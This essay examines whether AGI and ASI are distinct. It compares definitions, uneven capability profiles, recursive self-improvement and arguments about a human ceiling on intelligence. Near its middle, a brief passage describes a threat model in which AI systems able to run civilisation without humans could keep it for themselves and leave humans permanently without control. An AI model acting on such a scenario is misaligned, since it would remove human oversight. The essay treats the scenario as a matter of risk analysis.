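# Are AGI and ASI the Same Concept? AI-Driven AI Research, the Human Ceiling and Novel Reasoning

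## What AGI and ASI mean, and when they would be the same thing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at about the human level across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, in virtually all cognitive domains. Both terms describe a level of ability, whatever kind of machine reaches it. People disagree on whether AGI already exists. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model Astra. But two pioneers of the field interviewed by Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) still found today's systems lacking.

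The term "artificial intelligence" is older than "AGI" or "ASI". John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon used it in a 1955 research proposal. "AGI" later became the label of a small community that kept trying to build thinking machines after the rest of the field had lost interest. These researchers expected machines to reach the human level eventually and then pass it, so that AGI would become ASI. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

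AGI and ASI began as names for two stages of one development. Some people now think the difference has no practical importance, because the first AGI would become ASI almost at once or would already be ASI. That claim is partly about definitions and partly about machines and research, and the answer to the second part depends on which definitions are used.

### How current systems are built

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and computes which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that actually came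 next more probable. Predicting well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further and suggests in Musser's article that a system that masters language acquires an open-ended range of other abilities.

After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which developers set the model tasks, score its attempts and change its parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score may come from human raters, or from an automatic check of whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the right answer. Pretraining judges the model against what some human wrote, whereas reinforcement learning on a checkable task judges whether the attempt worked, so the model can succeed with a program that no human would have written.

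The same method can teach a model to use tools. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describe how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach its model o3 (2025) to search the web and call other programs while it reasons. They point out that tools change how models compare with humans. LLMs by themselves play mediocre chess, but a model that can download and run a chess engine plays superhuman chess.

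Developers can also get more out of a finished network by letting it work longer. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, a process called "reasoning", and extra computing power allows either longer chains of steps or more attempts in parallel. The parameters normally stay fixed during this process. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in 2025 that a system with o3's design could not acquire new skills from experience without an explicit update to its training, and they called learning on the fly an open research problem. A trained model is a digital object, though, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, stresses that its owner can copy it without loss, including the memory it has built up, and can start and stop copies at will, which is impossible with humans.

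### The main definitions

ASI, the stronger of the two concepts, came first. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is such an activity, it could design machines better than itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern version in *Superintelligence* (2014), an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans across virtually all domains" (quoted in Business Today).

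Definitions of AGI vary more. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) replaced the single threshold with a scale in *Position*, the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". A system is Emerging if it equals or is somewhat better than an unskilled person, Competent at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th, Virtuoso at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms all humans. Each level has a narrow and a general form. The chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold are Superhuman and narrow. A Superhuman general system is labelled ASI in the copy of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), so on this scale ASI is the highest level of AGI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason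 Gabriel object that generality also comes in degrees, and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they replace the division into narrow and general with five levels.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, borrowed from psychology instead. Their AGI matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make that measurable they took Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists have drawn up from more than a century of test data, and derived ten domains from it:

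- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics;
- on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval;
- visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

Each domain counts for 10 per cent, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI. The definition sets the target as one educated person, not "a superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know, and leaves out physical skill and economic value. Google DeepMind has since taken a similar approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which classifies the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

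Genewein and colleagues define ASI as far more capable than AGI. Their AGI is roughly as intelligent as a single human, performing at the median level on most cognitive tasks. Their ASI must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For a team of 20,000, that means outperforming 200,000 person-years of expert work within about a year. The human team may use only technology available in 2010, because otherwise humans could in theory match ASI at anything by building ASI and giving it the task.

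| Definition | Term | Whom the system must match or beat | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Ultraintelligent machine | Any individual, however clever (far surpass) | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom (2014) | Superintelligence | Humans (greatly exceed) | Virtually all domains |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | AGI | Humans (outperform) | Most economically valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | AGI in levels, with ASI at the top | Skilled adults at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile; for ASI, all humans | A wide range of tasks |
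| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | AGI | One well-educated adult (match or exceed) | Ten cognitive domains |
| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | AGI | The median individual (match) | Most cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts over ten years (outperform) | Virtually all tasks |

Small differences in the third column change which systems qualify. Good's machine has to beat every individual, so a system could qualify and still lose to a large company or a research field. Genewein and colleagues identify their AGI with the Competent level of the Morris scale, but the two match only loosely. Their standard is the median adult, who cannot draft a contract or translate from Finnish, whereas the Competent level uses the median *skilled* adult, who for those tasks is a lawyer or a translator.

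### How companies and governments use the words

In everyday use, the meaning of "AGI" has drifted towards ASI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI. He treats the level of intelligence as separate from generality, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early LLMs were general but barely articulate. By that standard AGI arrived years ago, as he and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a much more demanding definition among its samples, under which AGI begins when an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine.

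Companies have reasons to stretch the term AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan note that AI firms have strong incentives to declare some coming system to be AGI, because they have promised it within a few years and their valuations may partly depend on that promise. OpenAI created a five-step scale of progress in 2024, and Fortune (2024) had to ask in its report where ASI belonged on it. One step was AI that does the work of an organisation, which is closer to Genewein's ASI than to what the median individual can do.

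The United States government has done the most to blur the terms. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the text, in which the new term covers exactly the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The law defines these as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so a program that recommends films counts as "super intelligence".

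The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, but only Congress can change the statute. The law firm Arnold & Porter tells its clients in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that very little changes for now. Agencies have taken up the term anyway. By late November the Food and Drug Administration and the Commerce Department were using it, and Trump had announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make it compulsory, although IBTimes UK's *‘The Path To Losing All 50 States’* found no formal step by the commission. Official American documents from this period that mention super intelligence are about AI in general and are not evidence that anyone in government believes ASI has arrived.

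### Three ways to be the same

Someone who calls AGI and ASI the same thing may mean any of three things. They are the same *in meaning* if both words refer to the same systems. They are the same *in time* if the words differ in meaning but the time between the first AGI and the first ASI is negligible. They are the same *for practical purposes* if the difference gives nobody a reason to act differently.

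Anyone can make AGI and ASI mean the same thing by definition. For instance, if we adopt the definition of AGI that refers to the smartest humans, there is trivially no interval between the two. This implies nothing about how machines develop. The stretch of progress between a median-level system and one that outdoes a research field is as long as before, although it is no longer called the interval between AGI and ASI.

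The claim that AGI and ASI would arrive at almost the same time is a prediction, and whether the gap between them is negligible depends on who has to act during it. Two months would be negligible for a legislature that takes two years to pass a law, but it is a fair amount of time for a laboratory that wants to test one system before building the next.

Anyone who claims that AGI and ASI are practically the same has to say for which purpose, because the answer doesn't depend only on how much time separates them. Even if ASI followed AGI within a week, the difference would matter to a company that could still halt its work before ASI arrived. If ASI came ten years later, but the first AGI had already put most people out of work, the arrival of ASI might change little for someone planning for unemployment.

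### Median-level and expert-level AGI

The gap between AGI and ASI depends mainly on whether AGI includes the ability to do research. The median adult has never done research, so a system that performs at the median level on most cognitive tasks could qualify as AGI without ever having established anything new. Anyone who argues that such a system would promptly start improving AI is assuming an ability that the definition does not include.

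If AGI means a system that matches experts across nearly all cognitive work, it must be able to do research, because experts in mathematics, biology or machine learning do research for a living. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes AGI as a system that could do original, cutting-edge research and run a company, like the ten most competent people the reader knows of rolled into one. It describes superintelligence as capable of feats beyond any human or any collection of humans.

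The other definitions fall in between. Research is economically valuable work, but OpenAI's charter requires only most such work, so a system might qualify without being able to do research. On the Morris scale, the answer depends on which tasks are included. If research is one of them, the comparison is with people who do research, and even the Competent level requires matching the median researcher.

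Research can also be graded by whether it produces a new combination of known ideas, a new result established with existing concepts, or a new concept, as natural selection once was. Working scientists routinely produce new combinations and results but seldom new concepts, so an expert-level AGI must be able to produce new results but could probably do without new concepts. It is harder to see how an ASI by Genewein's standard could do without them, since a field of 20,000 people may well come up with one or two in ten years.

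Genewein and colleagues remark that a system that matches but does not exceed human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. They don't divide that range further. On this view, though, an AGI defined as expert-level is already partway from their AGI to their ASI.

### Uneven profiles

The comparison so far has treated ability as a single quantity, but real systems are far above the human level in some skills and far below it in others. Many writers call such uneven profiles "jagged". In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored the full 10 points each in mathematics and in reading and writing, but 0 in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. Its total was 57 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-4, released in 2023.

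In a hypothetical example of such a profile, four skills reach the level of the median human in years 0, 1, 2 and 6, and each takes three more years to pass groups of experts.

| Skill (invented) | Reaches the median human | Passes expert groups |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling knowledge | Year 0 | Year 3 |
| Writing programs | Year 1 | Year 4 |
| Interpreting images | Year 2 | Year 5 |
| Learning from experience | Year 6 | Year 9 |

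If AGI requires all four skills at the median level, it arrives in year 6, when the last of them reaches that level. ASI arrives three years later, in year 9. But the system that becomes AGI in year 6 has been superhuman at recalling knowledge since year 3, at programming since year 4 and at images since year 5. Genewein and colleagues expect the first real AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models already exceed humans in many respects. So the impression that AGI "would already be ASI" is partly right, since it holds for three of the four skills.

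The interval between AGI and ASI depends on how the definitions are worded. Genewein defines AGI as reaching the median level on *most* tasks and ASI as superiority on *virtually all*. If three skills out of four count as most, AGI arrives in year 2 and ASI still arrives in year 9, so the interval grows from three years to seven with no change in the machines.

One can put the example in general terms. Let mᵢ be the date at which skill i reaches the median, and dᵢ the further time it needs to pass expert groups. When AGI requires every skill,

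interval = max(mᵢ + dᵢ) − max(mᵢ).

The gap between AGI and ASI can never be shorter than d for the skill that reached the median last. In the example, if learning from experience needed only six months to get from the median to past the experts, ASI would arrive in year 6.5, half a year after AGI. Anyone who expects AGI and ASI to nearly coincide must therefore expect the slowest skill to move quickly from the median to past the experts. That could happen, since the system's other skills are superhuman by then and may help developers fix the remaining weakness. It is just as conceivable that whatever made the skill slow to reach the median will keep it slow afterward.

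Summary scores can hide all this. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging domain scores lets excellence in one domain make up for a total lack of ability in another. With ten equally weighted domains, a system with no long-term memory storage could still score 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem at the threshold, because they count only 100 per cent as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore concludes that the systems in their study fail the test of the well-educated adult, which requires parity across the full profile. The averages mislead only if readers take a score of 57 per cent to mean that a system is more than halfway to AGI.

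### The objection that AGI is not a milestone

If skills arrive one by one, the arrival of AGI may not be much of an event. Kapoor and Narayanan argued this in 2025, when some commentators were calling o3 a kind of AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project an unmistakable milestone and changed world politics at once. In their view, no single capability threshold stands out as the one that matters, so an observer could not tell when a system had crossed it. They also argue that a capable system changes the economy only as firms build products around it, train their staff and reorganise, and as lawmakers adapt the rules. With electricity, computing and the internet, this took decades. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3 per cent, and the period was extraordinary because that growth lasted so long.

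They have another argument against definitions like the one in OpenAI's charter. As machines take over tasks, those tasks become cheap and humans move to others, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" keeps changing. They conclude that people can only say in retrospect whether a given system was AGI.

If they are right, AGI and ASI would be alike in practice because neither date would make much difference, which is the opposite of the usual reason. Their case is strong for the economy at large. It is weaker for AI research, the activity that decides how soon ASI follows AGI, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers, retrained staff in other industries or new laws. The lack of a sharp line between AGI and ASI also doesn't shorten the distance between them. Genewein and colleagues also treat intelligence as a continuum, using the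 Legg-Hutter measure, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks. They too doubt that human-level AGI would bring a single step change, and think a series of changes may be more likely. But they find plenty of room on the continuum between a median adult and a research field.

Some writers on AI risk define the terms by technological progress rather than by comparison with individual humans. On this proposal, AI counts as AGI once it can sustain technological progress indefinitely without humanity, at whatever speed. ASI corresponds to technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has worked out how to build nearly everything the laws of physics allow. A system that does every human job but no more would therefore be AGI. Under these definitions, a long gap between AGI and ASI would be unsurprising, because AI systems that do research but learn slowly could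 qualify as AGI and still be decades from technological maturity.

It also separates whether AGI and ASI are the same in practice from whether they arrive at the same time. AI systems that can maintain and develop a technological civilisation by themselves could also keep one for themselves, so humans could permanently lose control at the AGI stage, even if ASI were far off. The difference between AGI and ASI would hardly matter for that danger, but it would matter a great deal for which diseases have cures by a given year.

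### What the claim assumes

Apart from how the terms are defined, the view that AGI and ASI coincide rests on three assumptions. The first is that AI effort would go into AI research and that the gains would compound, with better systems helping to build still better ones. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and I. J. Good described it in 1965. The second is that human intelligence is not a ceiling on what AI can reach. The third is that AI systems can do new research, not only recombine their training data.

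They depend on one another to some extent. Gains are unlikely to keep compounding if the systems never find anything new, but the discoveries need not be major. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms to the accumulation of many small changes, and only a minor part to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. New combinations of existing ideas and modest new results could keep the gains compounding for quite some time.

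Copying an expert-level system might be enough to reach ASI, without compounding or minds above the human level. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. To match the 200,000 person-years of their imagined human team within one year, an owner would need 200,000 copies at human speed, or 20,000 at ten times that speed. The copies would have to cooperate at least as well as the best human organisations, and the problem would have to divide among them. Copying does much less for a median-level AGI, because 200,000 median adults do not replace a research field.

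None of this can make "AGI" and "ASI" mean the same thing, because their meanings depend on how we define them. The table therefore covers the other two senses of "the same". In the table, "new research" means at least new results.

| Gains compound | No human ceiling | New research | Same in time? | Same for practical purposes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the loop runs fast; slower from a median-level start, since the system must first reach expert level | Yes, for anyone who cannot act within the interval |
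| No | Yes | Yes | Only through copying; otherwise ASI comes at the pace of ordinary research | Where copies of an expert-level system can do the work of a large expert group |
| Yes | No | Yes | Only through copying, which compounding makes cheaper; no single system goes far beyond the best humans | As in the row above |
| No | No | Yes | Copying alone: yes, if AGI is expert-level, hardware is plentiful and the copies coordinate well | For problems that divide into parallel parts |
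| Either | Either | No | No; a median-level AGI may arrive, but ASI, which has to outdo expert researchers, does not | Only for work that needs no new results |

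## Theoretical arguments on whether human intelligence is an upper limit

If machines cannot think better than humans, AGI is still possible, but ASI would have to come from running human-level systems faster or in greater numbers. The case against such a human ceiling has four steps:

1. The brain is a physical system, so engineers can in principle build other physical systems that do what it does.
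2. The brain works within tight limits on size, energy and signal speed, which come from biology.
3. Machines escape those limits.
4. A system that escapes them can become more capable than any human.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends the idea that the brain is a machine and finds that most objections don't refute it. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build artificial systems that use the same processes. Someone who believes that a nonphysical mind steers the brain could still object, but Chalmers sees little evidence for such a mind. The serious disagreement is about whether a system would think better without the brain's limits.

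### What limits a brain

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the resting body uses. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, and for most of human evolution scarce food limited how much energy a brain could use. Nerve cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second.

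A nerve signal travelling at 120 metres per second takes 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre travels about 250 kilometres in that time, so signals could cross a machine 250 kilometres wide as quickly as they cross a brain. Machines can also use much more power. A data centre that draws 20 megawatts has a million times the power supply of a brain, so even if its hardware did a thousandth as much thinking per watt, it could still do a thousand times as much thinking in total.

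These figures show that a machine can compute far more than a brain, but not what it could do with the extra computation. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit an upper bound on intelligence. Nick Bostrom goes further in *Superintelligence* and suggests that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, since they started one soon after they became able to. Both points make a ceiling at the human level unlikely, but gains above that level could still be small.

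### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system across many very general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than chimpanzees or dolphins.

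His evidence that better quality is possible comes partly from people with very specific deficits, such as those who cannot recognise or hum a simple tune although their minds are otherwise normal. Some talents therefore seem to depend on particular brain circuits, and there may be useful talents for which no human has the circuit. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody can name such a talent and check.

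A ceiling on the quality of intelligence would still leave Bostrom's other two forms, speed and collective superintelligence, possible. Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not increase intelligence, so he would still count a human-level mind running a thousand times faster as human-level. Under Genewein's definition, an ASI need only outperform a large group of experts, by whatever means. How much speed and copying can add has to be calculated. Bostrom also thinks that a superintelligence of any of the three forms could, given time, develop the technology to build the other two.

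### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

Chalmers turned I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning unless a disaster, a lack of will or active prevention stops people or machines from using their abilities.

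By "AI" he means something close to a median-level AGI, and by "soon after" he means within decades, though he adds that "within years" would not be unreasonable. So a reader can accept the argument and still expect a long gap between AGI and ASI.

A human ceiling would block the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers defends this step with the idea of an *extendible method*, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Emulating a brain in software, neuron by neuron, has the same weakness, since a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. Programming, machine learning and simulated evolution look extendible to Chalmers, because developers can nearly always improve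 a program, a learning algorithm or an evolutionary process. He adds that even if the first AI came from emulation, it would probably help researchers find an extendible method.

Today's LLMs come from machine learning, which developers have been able to extend. But Chalmers's contrast between extendible methods and emulation suggests a worry that he didn't raise in 2010. Training a network to predict human writing might resemble emulation, in which case more training would make the copy more faithful without making it more capable than the original. The argument that a system trained to imitate humans levels off at human ability depends on this possibility.

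Chalmers's argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and "far beyond human" means a hundred times the human level, then 49 generations are enough, because 1.1 multiplied by itself 49 times is about 107. Chalmers also raises the case where the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. The gains then never stop, but the total increase never exceeds about 21 per cent, so the machines would pass the human level and stay just above it.

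Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing comparable. The example is weak because Turing also had an education and colleagues that most people lack. Whether returns to research diminish as fast as in the second series is an empirical question that the philosophical argument can't settle.

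He also restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It is enough if some ability, such as programming, amplifies itself and other abilities rise with it. This version better fits real systems, whose abilities are uneven, but its conclusion depends on how closely abilities are linked. Runaway progress in programming would not amount to ASI if, say, scientific judgement did not also improve.

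### The Legg-Hutter measure and AIXI

Chalmers assumed for most of his paper that some measure of intelligence exists. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a measure that makes no reference to humans. They score an agent, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions, by how well it does across all environments that a computer could simulate:

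Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- E is the set of all computable environments. Each includes a rule that hands out rewards, so that an environment is also a task.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
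- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight about a thousand times smaller.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward. No agent can have a higher weighted average than AIXI, though some can score higher in particular environments.

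Nothing in the measure's formula makes the human level special, and the scale continues up to AIXI. According to Genewein and colleagues, some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. In theory, then, more computation alone could take a system past any fixed level, including the human one.

AIXI implies much less about machines that people can build. It is incomputable, meaning that no computer can run it, and brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal step in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory with thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to build an engine. The score is just as hard to obtain. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, write that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. So nobody knows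 where a human stands on the scale. Humans might be near the bottom, or they might already be near the most that any feasible amount of computation can achieve. The mathematics allows both, so the argument has to rest on comparisons between brains and hardware.

The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. A different weighting would rank agents differently, and an average over all computable worlds may not reflect what matters in this one. Genewein and colleagues accept this criticism as fair and use the measure only as a guide.

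### Limits on any intelligence

An ASI would still face limits that apply to every possible mind. Genewein and colleagues list the main ones, and the last column of the table compares each with the human level.

| Limit | What it rules out | Relation to the human level |
|---|---|---|
| Physics: the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information | Unlimited computation in a finite space with finite energy | Far above the brain, whose signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light |
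| Computational complexity | Exact solutions to many large problems in a reasonable time | The same for humans, but good approximations often exist |
| Logic | A general method for deciding whether any given program will ever stop | The same for humans |
| Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement | Exact long-range forecasts of systems like the weather | Depends on instruments more than on minds |
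| The speed of experiments and of building things | Results before the physical process has run its course | The same for humans and already important in many sciences |

Computational complexity rarely sets a firm ceiling on intelligence, because a proof that a problem is hard usually leaves open how good an approximate answer could be. Perfect chess, for example, requires a search through more positions than any computer could handle, so even an ASI won't play provably perfect chess. But chess programs that use rules of thumb need very little computation to play far better than any human.

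The speed of experiments matters more. Suppose that human researchers spend a share w of a project waiting for experiments and the rest thinking, and that an AI system thinks s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

If waiting takes up a fifth of the time and the system thinks 100 times as fast, the project runs only 4.8 times as fast, and even faster thinking could not raise that above 5. Genewein's ASI has to match ten years of expert work in about a tenth of the time. It can't do this where waiting takes up more than a tenth of the project, unless it reduces the waiting by running fewer or better-chosen experiments or replacing some with simulations. But if a medical question requires five years of observing patients, no system can answer it in one. An AI system could therefore be far more intelligent than any human and still fail to meet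 Genewein's standard in parts of medicine, because the standard includes speed.

### Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could match human intelligence but denies that anything could have a fundamentally higher kind of intelligence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans universal explainers and bases his argument on computers. An adding machine can only add, but a computer with a small set of the right basic operations can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Such computers differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks human thought has made a similar jump to universality, so that any being able to create explanations can in principle understand anything that any other being can. If so, an AI could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can increase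 both by using computers.

One reply is that what a mind can do in principle may take it a very long time. A person with pencil and paper could carry out every step of a chess program's calculation, but a billion steps at one per second would take almost 32 years. Two minds that could eventually understand the same things could still differ enormously in how much they understand within a year.

It's also unclear whether humans have made the jump that Deutsch describes. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because it depends on a relation between temperature and pressure that nobody had discovered yet. He sees a similar but much larger gap between a human and a chimpanzee.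 Deutsch can answer that these gaps are different in kind, because a person from 1517 could learn the physics in a few years, while nobody can teach it to a chimpanzee.

They disagree about whether a mind could understand things that no amount of teaching would make clear to us. Neither side has a proof. The analogy with computers makes Deutsch's position coherent, but it doesn't establish that human brains are universal in the required sense. This question matters less to the difference between AGI and ASI than it may seem, because Deutsch concedes that machines could exceed us in speed and memory. Those advantages may be enough for a system that already matches experts to outperform a research field.

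### Chollet's argument from surroundings

François Chollet, creator of the Keras programming library, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that no machine could rapidly improve itself far beyond the human level. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces the essay's main points, which are that the brain is one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture, that the environment is currently the bottleneck, and that most human intelligence resides in civilisation. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expected intelligence to keep growing with civilisation and AI, but at a linear pace.

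Part of his case is the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when one averages over all possible problems. Chollet concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and its use here "not a promising sign", and Yudkowsky explained why with a coin. Suppose the coin has come up heads M times and tails N times, and nothing else is known about it. A rule named after the mathematician Laplace puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

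(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule would be useless if every sequence of tosses were equally likely, because the past would then carry no information about the future. But the real world has patterns, and the rule adapts to a coin with any bias, whereas a fixed guess of 73 per cent works for only one. A human is more general still and will notice if heads and tails alternate, which Laplace's rule cannot do. So some methods are more general than others in a world with patterns, and the theorem does not show that humans are the most general.

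Chollet also argued that intelligence is specialised. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not survive long, and children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky answers that people have learned to fly aircraft and walk on the Moon, for which evolution didn't prepare them. He also argues that brains evolved to need human contact because babies could be relied on to grow up among people, so the case of isolated children doesn't show that most of the ability lies outside the brain. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in their homes, in surroundings much like a child's, and the chimpanzees did not learn to talk, which supports Yudkowsky's view.

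The claim about civilisation is harder to dismiss, but it supports both sides. If much of human intelligence resides in libraries, methods and tools, an LLM trained on a large part of the written record has absorbed more of it than any person could read. But laboratories, institutions and unwritten skills aren't in the text, and a system that needs them can only progress as fast as they do. Chollet also pointed out that no human brain has designed something more intelligent than itself, but no single person has designed an airliner either. Laboratories full of people, and increasingly of AI systems, build AI, so the relevant designer is already a collective. His essay gives good reasons to expect slower gains above the human level, but no reason to expect a ceiling there.

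### The argument from imitation

Deutsch and Chollet make claims about intelligence in general. A narrower argument applies to LLMs, which learn at first by predicting human text. The measure of error in this stage is, in essence,

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x),

where p(x) is how often human writers continue a passage with x and q(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. L is lowest when q(x) equals p(x) for every x, so perfect training would produce a perfect imitation of human writers. If 30 per cent of them get a certain sum wrong, the ideal model gets it wrong 30 per cent of the time too. On this argument, more data and computing power bring the model closer to the human level and then leave it there.

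Yudkowsky replies in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it. A scientist writing the results section of a paper only has to report what happened in the experiment, whereas a model predicting the results has to work out how nature behaves. Similarly, a person can quickly multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by the primes, but a model predicting the primes from the product would have to factor a number that the best known algorithms may be unable to factor. Perfect prediction of human text would thus require abilities well beyond those of any human author.

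The reply shows that the training target doesn't limit models to human ability, but it doesn't show that training gets anywhere near the target. A model can lower its error far more easily by learning common patterns than by learning to factor large numbers, and where prediction is too hard it can spread its probability over many possible answers. Even a perfect predictor, if asked to continue an ordinary author's essay, will write like an ordinary author, whatever else it could do.

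Developers have ways around this. They can ask the model to continue the work of the best author rather than the average one, and because it is trained on the work of experts in every field, its knowledge can be broader than any one expert's. They can also run the model many times on the same problem and use a program to check the answers. If the model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts, 100 independent attempts have about an 87 per cent chance of including a correct one. The developers can then train the next model on the successful attempts. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works on a similar principle, and the game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed human players without learning from human games.

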